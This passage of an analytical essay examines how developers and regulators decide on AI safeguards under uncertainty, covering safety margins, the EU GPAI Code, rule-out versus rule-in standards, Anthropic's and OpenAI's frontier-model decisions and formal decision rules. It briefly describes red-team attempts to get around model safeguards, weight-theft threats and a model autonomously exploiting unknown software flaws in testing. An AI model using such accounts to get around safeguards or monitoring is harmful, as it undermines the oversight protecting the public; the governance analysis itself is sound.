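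Uplift ratios also need a different calculation from doses. Suppose a regulator considers fivefold uplift dangerous. Dividing five by a safety factor of ten gives a threshold of 0.5, but a model that makes no difference has an uplift of 1, so even a useless model would exceed it. Dividing only the increase above 1 gives 1 + 4/10 = 1.4, which is about what Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. Under this rule, the mid-2025 models would have been at the threshold for precautions, although Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant uplift.

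Toxicologists can check their safety factors against data on substances, mostly medicines, that researchers have given to both animals and people. For mass-casualty weapons, AI evaluators have no paired results from safe and dangerous tests to check theirs against. A factor of ten would therefore be a policy choice about how cautious to be, not an estimate of how far attackers differ from volunteers.

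### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes safety margins in its guidance for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer that signs the code must set criteria for deciding whether each "systemic risk", the EU's term for certain large-scale harms, is acceptable. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must apply them "incorporating a safety margin" and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, then assess the risks again.

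The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- The sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment
- The assessment itself, for example if evaluators failed to bring out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- The safeguards, for example if someone gets around them or switches them off

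The Code sets no minimum size for the margin and does not specify how to combine the three areas. A developer that added three small allowances would get a much smaller margin than one that multiplied three factors of ten. Developers must give details of their margins in the Model Report they send to the EU's AI Office, so officials can at least ask for their reasons.

Risk estimates under the Code may be numbers, ranges or words such as "moderate". Words give the developer flexibility where it has little data, but they make a safety margin hard to check. An official can verify that a developer acted at 30% after setting the danger level at 50%, but it is much less clear how far "moderate" is from "critical".

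The Code's examples don't include the gap between safe and dangerous tasks, although it is clearly a limitation of the assessment. The suggestion to check the accuracy of past assessments is practical for fraud, where officials can compare predictions with later losses, but there is almost no such record for mass-casualty weapons.

Developers may ignore the Code and show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

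A margin on a test score also protects people only if the score rises before the danger does. Barnett and Thiergart discuss the "safety buffer" in early policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which relied on models showing weaker warning signs before they became dangerous. They point out that the buffer could fail if the gap between warning sign and danger were smaller than expected and a model crossed it between tests. It could also fail if a single advance, such as better supporting software, produced the warning sign and the danger at once. Testing more often can reduce the first problem, but the second would leave no time to react.

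### Asking experts for a range

Where no data exist, a decision owner can ask experts for a range. Bennekou and colleagues recommend formal methods for this when they can't offer a default value, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists expert panels among the ways to gather information about a risk. The panel's organisers would define one quantity precisely, such as the share of people who would complete the second stage after completing the first with a model's help. Each expert would give low, middle and high values with reasons, and could revise them after hearing the others.

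Experts have only a short track record of forecasting AI uplift. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues clearly overestimated how many novices would finish the Active Site tasks. They may also have overestimated the uplift, but this is less certain because their median forecasts implied that AI would roughly double the success rate, and the trial can't exclude an effect of that size.

One trial isn't enough to show that experts usually exaggerate, so it would be unwise to discount their estimates for the dangerous step because of it. More trials would help identify who forecasts well on safe tasks, but nobody can check whether the same people would be right about the dangerous task.

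How the organisers combine the answers also matters. Suppose that five experts put the highest plausible uplift on the unmeasured stage of the earlier example at 1, 1.5, 3, 5 and 10. The upper limits on uplift for the whole attack are then 2.6, 3.9, 7.8, 13 and 26. Reporting only the median, 7.8, would hide one expert's view that the second stage could become almost no obstacle. That expert might be careless, or might know of a technique that the others have missed.

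Climate scientists have a similar problem, because several dozen modelling groups make different predictions. They usually combine the results into a single projection. Manski and two colleagues recommend instead that policymakers consider several credible models and recognise that any of them may be right. This approach also suits AI risk, at least until someone can show which experts deserve more weight.

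### False precision

Numbers like these can make guesses look like measurements. An official who hears that a model could make an attack 26 times more likely may remember the number but forget that it was calculated without any assumption about the second stage and depends on an unmeasured baseline. A developer could quote 2.6 and leave out the assumption used to calculate it.

This is a good reason to round the figures and print the assumption next to each one. It doesn't justify returning to words alone, since calling the risk "low" can hide the same assumption. A single best estimate would be more misleading than a range because it would conceal how little the data settle. Manski calls the habit of giving such estimates "incredible certitude" and blames it partly on a public and a profession that reward definite answers.

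Deliberate pessimism can mislead too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits may backfire when someone uses them in a later calculation, and recommends being candid instead of conservative. Quigley and colleagues also note that pessimism compounds when analysts combine such limits. If two groups of 100 volunteers each attempt a different stage and nobody succeeds, the limit for each stage is 3%. But if both true rates were 3%, both groups would fail completely less than once in 400 times, so multiplying the limits gives a bound far more cautious than 95%.

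The analysts should therefore report the range as they see it, and the decision owner should add the safety margin once, openly. If the testers, the analysts and the decision owner each add a factor of ten without telling the others, the final figure will include a safety margin of 1,000 that none of them intended.

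## Who has to prove what when the evidence is missing

After the analysts report their range, the decision owner still needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose the model in the opening example, which did well on written questions, gave novices little help in a laboratory. The reviewers estimate a 20% chance (an invented figure) that the model would materially help a novice attacker.

Under a rule-out standard, precautions apply unless the evidence excludes the dangerous capability. If excluding it requires a probability below 5%, the developer has to add safeguards whenever the probability is 5% or higher. Under a rule-in standard, precautions apply only once the evidence establishes the capability. If establishing it requires a probability above 80%, the developer can release the model as it is whenever the probability is 80% or lower. Two developers who agree that the probability is between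 5% and 80% could therefore make opposite decisions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained an explicit rule-out standard. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, the company had to show four things:

- It had identified the most likely and most serious threat models, and was not leaving out one that carried substantial risk.
- Its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
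- Researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results out of the model, even with its safety training removed.
- It had forecast, at least informally, how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic couldn't show all this, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. It expected that it might do this for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

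OpenAI's 2025 framework seems closer to a rule-in standard. It requires safeguards when OpenAI decides, by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, that a model has reached a threshold. If the model stays below the preset scores on the automated tests, the advisory group may conclude that it has not reached the threshold and recommend nothing further. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to reach a threshold, and it has sometimes applied them before deciding whether a model had reached one.

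### The case for acting on doubt

The argument for a rule-out standard goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may run the study that would settle whether the model is dangerous.
2. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model would cost far more than wrongly restricting a safe one.
3. Precautions are affordable.
4. If we can't resolve a doubt, and precautions cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, we should take them.
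5. Doubt should therefore be enough to trigger precautions.

The first premise is a strong objection to a rule-in standard for mass-casualty weapons. Without the bridge study, little short of an attack or a near miss could establish that a model helps novices, and by then precautions would be too late. But the lack of that study also makes a rule-out standard very hard to meet. A developer can meet it while its models still fail proxy tasks that an attacker would have to be able to do. Once the models pass those tasks, no permitted study can completely exclude the danger. From then on, the results of permitted studies could not change the decision under either standard, if it were applied strictly. A decision owner who wants the evidence to matter has to say in advance how much indirect evidence would count as ruling the danger out.

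The second premise is true of some harms and not others. In the terms used earlier, precautions that cost C are worth taking when dL, the chance of danger times the expected harm if the model is dangerous, is greater than C, or

d > C / L.

With the earlier invented figures of $1 billion for C and $10 trillion for L, a chance of 1 in 10,000 is enough to justify caution. If a model might help with fraud that would do only $2 billion in harm, the chance would have to be above 1 in 2. The same reasoning therefore supports a rule-out standard for pandemics and something close to a rule-in standard for smaller harms.

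The result also depends heavily on L, which is a guess. Someone who thinks nearly all attackers would fail or be caught even with a dangerous model's help might set L a thousand times lower, and would then want a 10% chance of danger before acting. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) places biological attacks with AI among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and acknowledges that the company's staff also debate the size of the risk.

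As for the third premise, Anthropic reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that introduced its new policy, that it put its first set of stronger safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. The company doubts that it could do the same for more dangerous models. RAND judged that the strongest level of protection for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

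The difficulty of meeting a rule-out standard also depends on how a developer releases its models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, but if it publishes the weights, users can remove any protection the model came with. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that passing the required safeguard tests might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights. For developers who publish weights, a rule-out standard may amount to a ban on release, which helps explain why supporters of open models resist it so strongly.

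### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

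On this view, an evaluator can demand more evidence for "this model is safe" than for "this model is dangerous" without being biased, provided that wrongly calling a model safe would be worse than the opposite mistake. The view also implies that neither standard is neutral. An evaluator who waits for the usual 95% confidence before reporting uplift has chosen to tolerate missed dangers to avoid false alarms.

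Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the choice to the people who will act on it. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might be used on children or on animals. The two uses require different levels of evidence that the batch is free of live virus, but the same probability could inform both decisions.

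This division of labour would be attractive for AI. The evaluators in the opening example would report 20%, and the decision owner, who answers for the outcome, would decide whether that was too high. Outsiders would also learn more from "20%" than from "we cannot rule it out", which could mean 1% or 60%.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 20%. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by reporting a range. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas raised an objection that is harder to avoid, that scientists make choices of this kind long before they calculate a probability. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist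 who counts borderline slides as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous.

AI evaluators face similar choices in deciding how to grade a partly correct attack plan or which version of a model to test. Anthropic compiles the best score that any version of a model achieved during training, which is a cautious choice. A reported probability would reflect these choices, so Jeffrey's division can't be complete. The division is still worth approximating if evaluators disclose the choices they made.

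Douglas later argued that values may legitimately affect how much evidence someone demands, but are not themselves evidence. A company that expects to lose customers because of a safeguard may consider that loss when deciding how sure it needs to be, but may not treat it as a reason to think the model is safe.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of the rule

Anthropic first acted on its rule-out standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers that block help with biological weapons. They also include more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at keeping criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these safeguards, and said it might remove or adjust them if it later found that the model was below the threshold that requires them.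 On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives the main results for both models, along with the limits the company had set for each test.

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in writing an attack plan | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
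| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Concern if better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Concern from 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |

In the first test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio between the scores, 2.53, was below the limit Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company decided it was too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

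That was a sensible reading with groups this small. Anthropic reports each average as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If this is a margin of error, the true average without the model could be as low as 12%, and the uplift could be more than fivefold. But the trial didn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous either, since every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Deloitte's specialists, who also questioned the model, thought it substantially increased risk in parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. A rule-in standard would probably have left Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards, even though it exceeded the rule-in limit on one of the virology tasks.

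Anthropic also seems to have added caution twice. It noted that written plans are a much weaker proxy for an attack than practical work, but kept a similar limit to be conservative. It then treated a result below that limit as too high. Both steps are defensible, but together they make it hard to say what level of uplift would have satisfied the company.

Sonnet 4 got easier treatment on some of the tests. Both of its virology scores were above the level that would rule the danger out, in the middle zone where Anthropic's procedure calls for further evaluation. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the rule-in limit, which is the reassurance one would offer under a rule-in standard. It also warned that the version of Sonnet 4 in the planning trial was probably less capable than the one it released. Other evidence favoured the model, including much lower uplift and Deloitte's judgement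 that it performed much like its predecessor, so the decision may well have been right. But Anthropic says it takes precautions when in doubt, so it should explain why it didn't do so here.

Test results were only one reason for the safeguards on Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to protect its next most advanced model this way, whether or not it had found this necessary by then. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed, and it wanted to start improving them in use. In Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, describes the policy as a "bias towards caution" when the company can't tell whether a model would help a novice terrorist.

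Anthropic never announced that the doubt about Opus 4 had been settled. In September 2025 it still described the safeguards as precautionary, and by February 2026 more capable models had replaced Opus 4. The company now plans to maintain or strengthen the ASL-3 safeguards for models that can help novices with known kinds of weapons. A provisional measure became standing policy without a finding either way. Anthropic had said what might lead it to relax the safeguards, but it had not set a date for deciding or a specific result that would be enough.

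### OpenAI's precautionary designations

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It said in the system card that it would treat the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month later, with that question about the agent still open, it applied the same label to GPT-5 for the same reason.

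In the cybersecurity case, by contrast, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring all uses of Astra in which the model could act on its own, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

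Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored perfectly on a benchmark of known software flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so evaluators built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

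OpenAI could settle its doubt by letting the model attempt the dangerous task on real software under controlled conditions. It still extrapolated, since the threshold refers to "many" systems and the published examples cover only a few. But extrapolating from one well-protected program to others is a much smaller step than extrapolating from a laboratory exercise to a weapon. The threshold also concerns what the model can do by itself, so nobody had to recruit would-be attackers and measure how much the model helped them.

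A test can establish only a lower limit on what a model can do, so it is easier to find that a model is dangerous than that it isn't, even in cybersecurity. We should therefore expect most provisional warnings that get resolved to end in a stronger warning. Even companies that were honest about their doubts would issue warnings and almost never withdraw them, a pattern that critics might take as a sign of exaggeration.

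The episode also shows that a developer can respond to doubt with some precautions but not all of them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August it paused only the work that failed to meet its stricter controls. If the halt applies only once OpenAI has found a model to be Critical, the partial pause complied with the framework. If OpenAI had to halt unless it could rule out that the model was Critical, the doubt would have been enough to stop all further development.

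Once OpenAI had established that Astra had the capability, the question was whether the safeguards were adequate. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That leaves about one request in twelve for classifiers and account monitoring to catch. OpenAI judged that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September.

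### The demand for evidence of marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argue that debates about open models often leave out marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the danger that existing technology already poses. They ask anyone who warns of a misuse risk to estimate this by describing the threat, the risk without open models, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and the remaining uncertainties. They found that research at the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models, and thought their framework helped to explain why it was low in some cases.

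Careless uses of a rule-out standard are open to a good objection. Nobody can prove that a chemistry textbook, a search engine or a university course will never help a terrorist, and we don't restrict them on that ground. If doubt alone justified precautions, a regulator could restrict almost anything, and those restricted would have no way to clear themselves. The restrictions would do certain harm for speculative benefits. That harm would fall heavily on open models, which let researchers examine a system directly and let small companies build on it without depending on a few large firms. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the public would bear the harm and be no safer.

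The paper predates models like Astra, so its judgement that risks are low in some cases may no longer hold, but the demand for a comparison still applies. Developers already accept part of this demand. They define their biology thresholds by comparison with earlier tools, and OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that people could not bring about with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the release and find that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

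The choice of comparison can hide a growing danger. Suppose ten models appear one after another, and each makes an attacker 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after the tenth an attacker is about 6.2 times as likely to succeed as at the start. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each can truthfully say that it added little. A fixed baseline such as 2021 or 2023 avoids this, but it exaggerates what any one company could achieve by holding back. A decision owner therefore needs the fixed baseline to see how much danger has built up and the comparison with current models to see how much of it her decision can change.

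For mass-casualty weapons, the demand for evidence of marginal risk can also become a rule-in standard that nobody can meet, because only the bridge study would measure that risk directly, and it cannot ethically be run. Kapoor and colleagues include uncertainty in their framework, so they don't have to ask for such proof, but anyone who cites them against every precaution is in effect asking for it.

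Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make a broader case against waiting in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are hard to measure, or that are unprecedented and so have left no record. The AI industry also produces much of the evidence and can choose what to disclose. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They propose starting with regulation that produces evidence, such as requiring developers to document and disclose what they know about risks, and they set out 15 goals for such rules.

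The comparison with tobacco is a fair warning about incentives, since a company that sells a product gains from each year in which the evidence is called inconclusive. But the comparison is imperfect. Smokers fell ill whether or not the companies cooperated, so independent researchers could eventually establish the danger. For mass-casualty weapons, even very good disclosure rules would strengthen only the evidence from permitted studies.

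The two groups disagree less than their titles might suggest. Someone who wants proof of marginal risk before a government restricts open models can consistently support rules that require developers to run and publish trials. Such rules are far less burdensome than a ban, so a much weaker suspicion is enough to justify them. The two groups disagree mainly about what to do if the permitted studies are finished and the danger is still uncertain.

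I think the burden of proof should depend on whether the missing evidence could be obtained. For fraud, persuasion and much of cybersecurity, researchers can get fairly direct evidence, and it is reasonable to ask for it before imposing lasting restrictions. Temporary restrictions may still make sense during testing, as with Astra in August. For mass-casualty weapons, the decisive study cannot ethically be run, so requiring direct evidence would always favour release. It is better to ask for a plausible threat model, substantial uplift on relevant safe tasks, and precautions whose drawbacks are small compared with the possible harm.

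### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company could apply its own safeguards and also use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic admitted that this attempt to persuade others had largely failed. Some of its models had clearly approached thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed them.

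Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where the evidence doesn't strongly show that a model's risk is either low or high, and gives biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. But passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported the Active Site trial in the hope of getting better evidence, but it considers those results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

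Anthropic concludes that its internal uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for action across the industry. This describes the politics accurately. A company can choose to accept the burden of a rule-out standard, but a government that imposes the same safeguards on everyone has to justify them to people who never agreed to them. Legislators therefore tend to ask for something closer to proof.

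If a 20% chance of danger is enough to make safeguards worthwhile at Anthropic, it should also be enough at another company with an equally capable model, provided the safeguards are similarly burdensome there. But the burden differs between developers and is a particular problem for those who publish weights, which weakens the case for applying the same reasoning to everyone. A stated probability with reasons would also be more useful to legislators than the phrase "cannot rule out", because they could examine and dispute it.

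### What changed in 2026

Anthropic previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, and to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't. The current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends that all developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following such industry-wide recommendations alone and unconditionally, though it expects to meet this one for known kinds of weapons. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

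The new recommendation is still formally a rule-out standard, because the developer has to argue for safety and nobody else has to prove danger. Under the old policy, a developer first had to show that a model lacked a dangerous capability. Now it can assume the model has that capability and argue that attackers won't be able to use it, either through the developer's products or by stealing the weights. The developer can test much of that argument without a bridge study by hiring people to attack its safeguards.

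This is an improvement where safeguards are good. It helps less when attackers can get around them in ways the testers missed, or when the developer wants to publish the weights. The policy also does not define what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

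Critics think Anthropic relaxed its standards when they became hard to meet, and they can point to earlier changes as well. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, promised to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time the company reached ASL-3. A later revision replaced this promise, and when Anthropic activated ASL-3 it had not yet said what the ASL-4 safeguards would involve. Anthropic's change log (2026) also records an amendment of 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Until then, the security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been realistic, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

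The 2026 rewrite went further. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argues that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start if it had meant one. This seems fair, since outsiders had reason to read the earlier text as a promise that Anthropic would restrict itself regardless of competitors, and some presumably trusted the company partly for that reason.

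Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger depends on the whole industry. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, because one company's restraint can't make the public safe from another company's model. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and it is most tempting when a developer has the most to lose by holding back. Even if it gives Anthropic a reason not to stop alone, it doesn't explain why Anthropic should judge whether its own safety argument is strong.

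Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about who should judge safety. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Without such third parties, a rule-out standard places the burden of proof on a company that can also revise the standard and decide when it has met it. Perrigo noted in 2025 that breaking the policy carried no outside penalty except possible damage to the company's reputation. The EU's supervisory powers have since changed this for models sold in the EU, though the developer still makes the first judgement.

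## Choosing among release, restriction and delay

A decision owner who knows she should take precautions still has to choose which ones. In the opening example, the developer could release the model openly, release it with safeguards and give vetted researchers fuller access, or withhold it. The table gives invented losses for each option, in arbitrary units.

| | If the model gives no serious uplift | If it gives serious uplift |
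|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 1,000 |
| Safeguards and vetted access | 10 | 100 |
| Withholding | 60 | 60 |

The losses include the harm from misuse and the benefits that students, doctors and scientists miss. Safeguards add a loss of 10 because they take money to run and sometimes block legitimate requests. If the model is dangerous, they prevent 91% of the harm, leaving 90 units. Withholding the model creates a loss of 60 whether or not it is dangerous, because nobody can use it.

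Manski notes that decision theorists agree nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good whatever the truth turns out to be, and better in at least one case. This test eliminates none of the three options. Open release is best if the model is harmless, and withholding is best if it is dangerous. Safeguards are better than withholding if the model is harmless and better than open release if it is dangerous.

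### Four decision rules

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among the options that remain. The table applies four of them to the invented costs.

| What the decision owner tries to keep low | Open release | Safeguards | Withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, if serious uplift has a 20% probability | 200 | 28 | 60 | Safeguards |
| Worst possible cost | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | Withholding |
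| Largest regret | 940 | 40 | 60 | Safeguards |
| Worst expected cost, for probabilities from 2% to 40% | 400 | 46 | 60 | Safeguards |

When someone can supply a probability of serious uplift, the standard rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If that probability is p, the expected loss is 1,000p for open release, 10 + 90p for safeguards, and 60 for withholding. Open release therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is below 10/910, or about 1.1%. Safeguards have the lowest from there up to 50/90, or about 56%, and withholding has the lowest above that.

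A decision owner without a probability could choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule called maximin. She would withhold the model, since the loss from withholding is never more than 60. But the rule depends only on each option's worst outcome. Even if withholding meant a loss of 99, she would still prefer it to safeguards, and so lose 89 more units if the model is harmless to save one unit if it is dangerous.

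An option's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best option she could have chosen had she known the truth. If the model is dangerous, the best option has a loss of 60, so open release has a regret of 940 and safeguards have a regret of 40. If it is harmless, withholding has a regret of 60. Safeguards therefore have the smallest maximum regret. Manski recommends minimizing maximum regret when choosing medical treatments, because this rule accounts for the size of a mistake as well as its probability.

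A weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option nobody chooses can change its result. Suppose the developer could also withhold the model and pay for public defences. The loss would be 200 if the model is harmless, but only 10 if it is dangerous, because the defences would also protect people from similar models made by other companies. The largest regret for safeguards rises from 40 to 90, while the largest for withholding alone stays at 60. The decision owner would therefore switch from safeguards to withholding alone, even though she rejects the new option.

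If analysts can give a range of probabilities, for example from bounds or an expert panel, the decision-maker can choose the option whose worst expected loss within that range is lowest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) calls this rule Γ-maximin. It becomes ordinary maximin when the range is 0% to 100%. For a range of 2% to 40%, safeguards have the lowest expected loss at every probability, so people who accept the range and the loss estimates don't need to agree on how cautious to be. If the top of the range were above 56%, however, the rule would favour withholding, even if nearly all the experts gave much lower figures.

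All this depends on the costs as much as on the probabilities. Let s be the cost of safeguards, W the cost of withholding, L the harm from openly releasing a dangerous model, and r the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards. Safeguards are the cheapest option when p lies between

s / ((1 − r)L) and (W − s) / (rL).

If L were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the two limits would fall to about 0.11% and 5.6%. At a probability of 20%, the decision owner would then withhold the model.

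### What the missing study could change

A bridge study matters to this choice only if it could move the probability that the model is dangerous across one of the two limits. Suppose the decision owner puts that probability at 20% and therefore chooses safeguards, with an expected loss of 28. A perfect study would let her release the model openly if it is harmless and withhold it if it is dangerous, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 60 = 12. The study is worth 28 − 12 = 16 units if it costs nothing and endangers nobody.

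A less conclusive study may have no value because it could not change her decision. If it could only lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 10% or raise it to 40%, she would choose safeguards either way. Lowering the probability from 20% to 1.1% would require a result more than 22 times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous. Raising it to 56% would require a result five times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. Trials on safe tasks will rarely provide such strong evidence about a dangerous task.

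A trial also has little value if its result would cross a limit only slightly. Suppose a permitted trial would move the probability to either 5% or 60%. At 60%, the loss is 60 units from withholding and 64 from safeguards, so the trial saves four units. It saves nothing at 5%, so on average it is worth about one unit.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of information by how much it reduces the largest regret. By that measure, the perfect study is worth 40 units instead of 16, because it removes all the regret from choosing safeguards. The figure is higher because it doesn't depend on how unlikely the dangerous case is.

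Better safeguards can also make the study less important. If they let through 5% of the harm instead of 9%, the total loss from releasing a dangerous model with safeguards would be 10 + 50 = 60, the same as from withholding it. The upper limit would then be 100%, and the decision owner could choose between safeguards and withholding without knowing whether the model is dangerous. Testers can lawfully attack safeguards, so a developer can learn much more about r than about p. But r also depends on how real attackers would use what gets through, which testers can only estimate.

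### When the worst case should decide

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued that precautions against worst-case scenarios make sense when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes (Knightian uncertainty).

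*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) considers when such uncertainty justifies maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, and uses AI as one of its examples. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made most sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

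Sunstein objects that the condition about gains rarely holds. The case for precautions is trivial when they require giving up almost nothing, but eliminating every worst-case scenario for AI would deprive people of large gains in money, health and safety.

Economists have also objected that maximin implies infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this criticism assumes the chooser has probabilities, which she lacks under Knightian uncertainty. Milton Friedman and others thought people always have them, because their choices reveal what they believe. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and one could calculate probabilities from those choices, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He is also doubtful about treating all the possibilities as equally likely, because that would give serious uplift a probability of one-half in the table,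 but only one-third if someone added a column for mild uplift.

He accepts, however, that regulators usually know something, such as that a probability lies between 1% and 5%. Maximin is then harder to defend. If the probability of serious uplift were known to be below 0.05%, open release would have an expected loss of at most 0.5 units, while withholding would lose 60. AI evaluators usually learn something about uplift from the permitted studies, but seldom enough to set a bound that low, so the rule that uses a range of probabilities suits their position better than maximin does.

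Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what the decision owner would lose by avoiding it. In the invented table, moving from open release to safeguards reduces the worst-case loss by 900 and adds a loss of 10 if the model is harmless. Moving from safeguards to withholding reduces the worst-case loss by only 40 and adds a loss of 50 if the model is harmless. His reasoning therefore strongly supports safeguards but gives little support for withholding.

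### If precaution forbids every option

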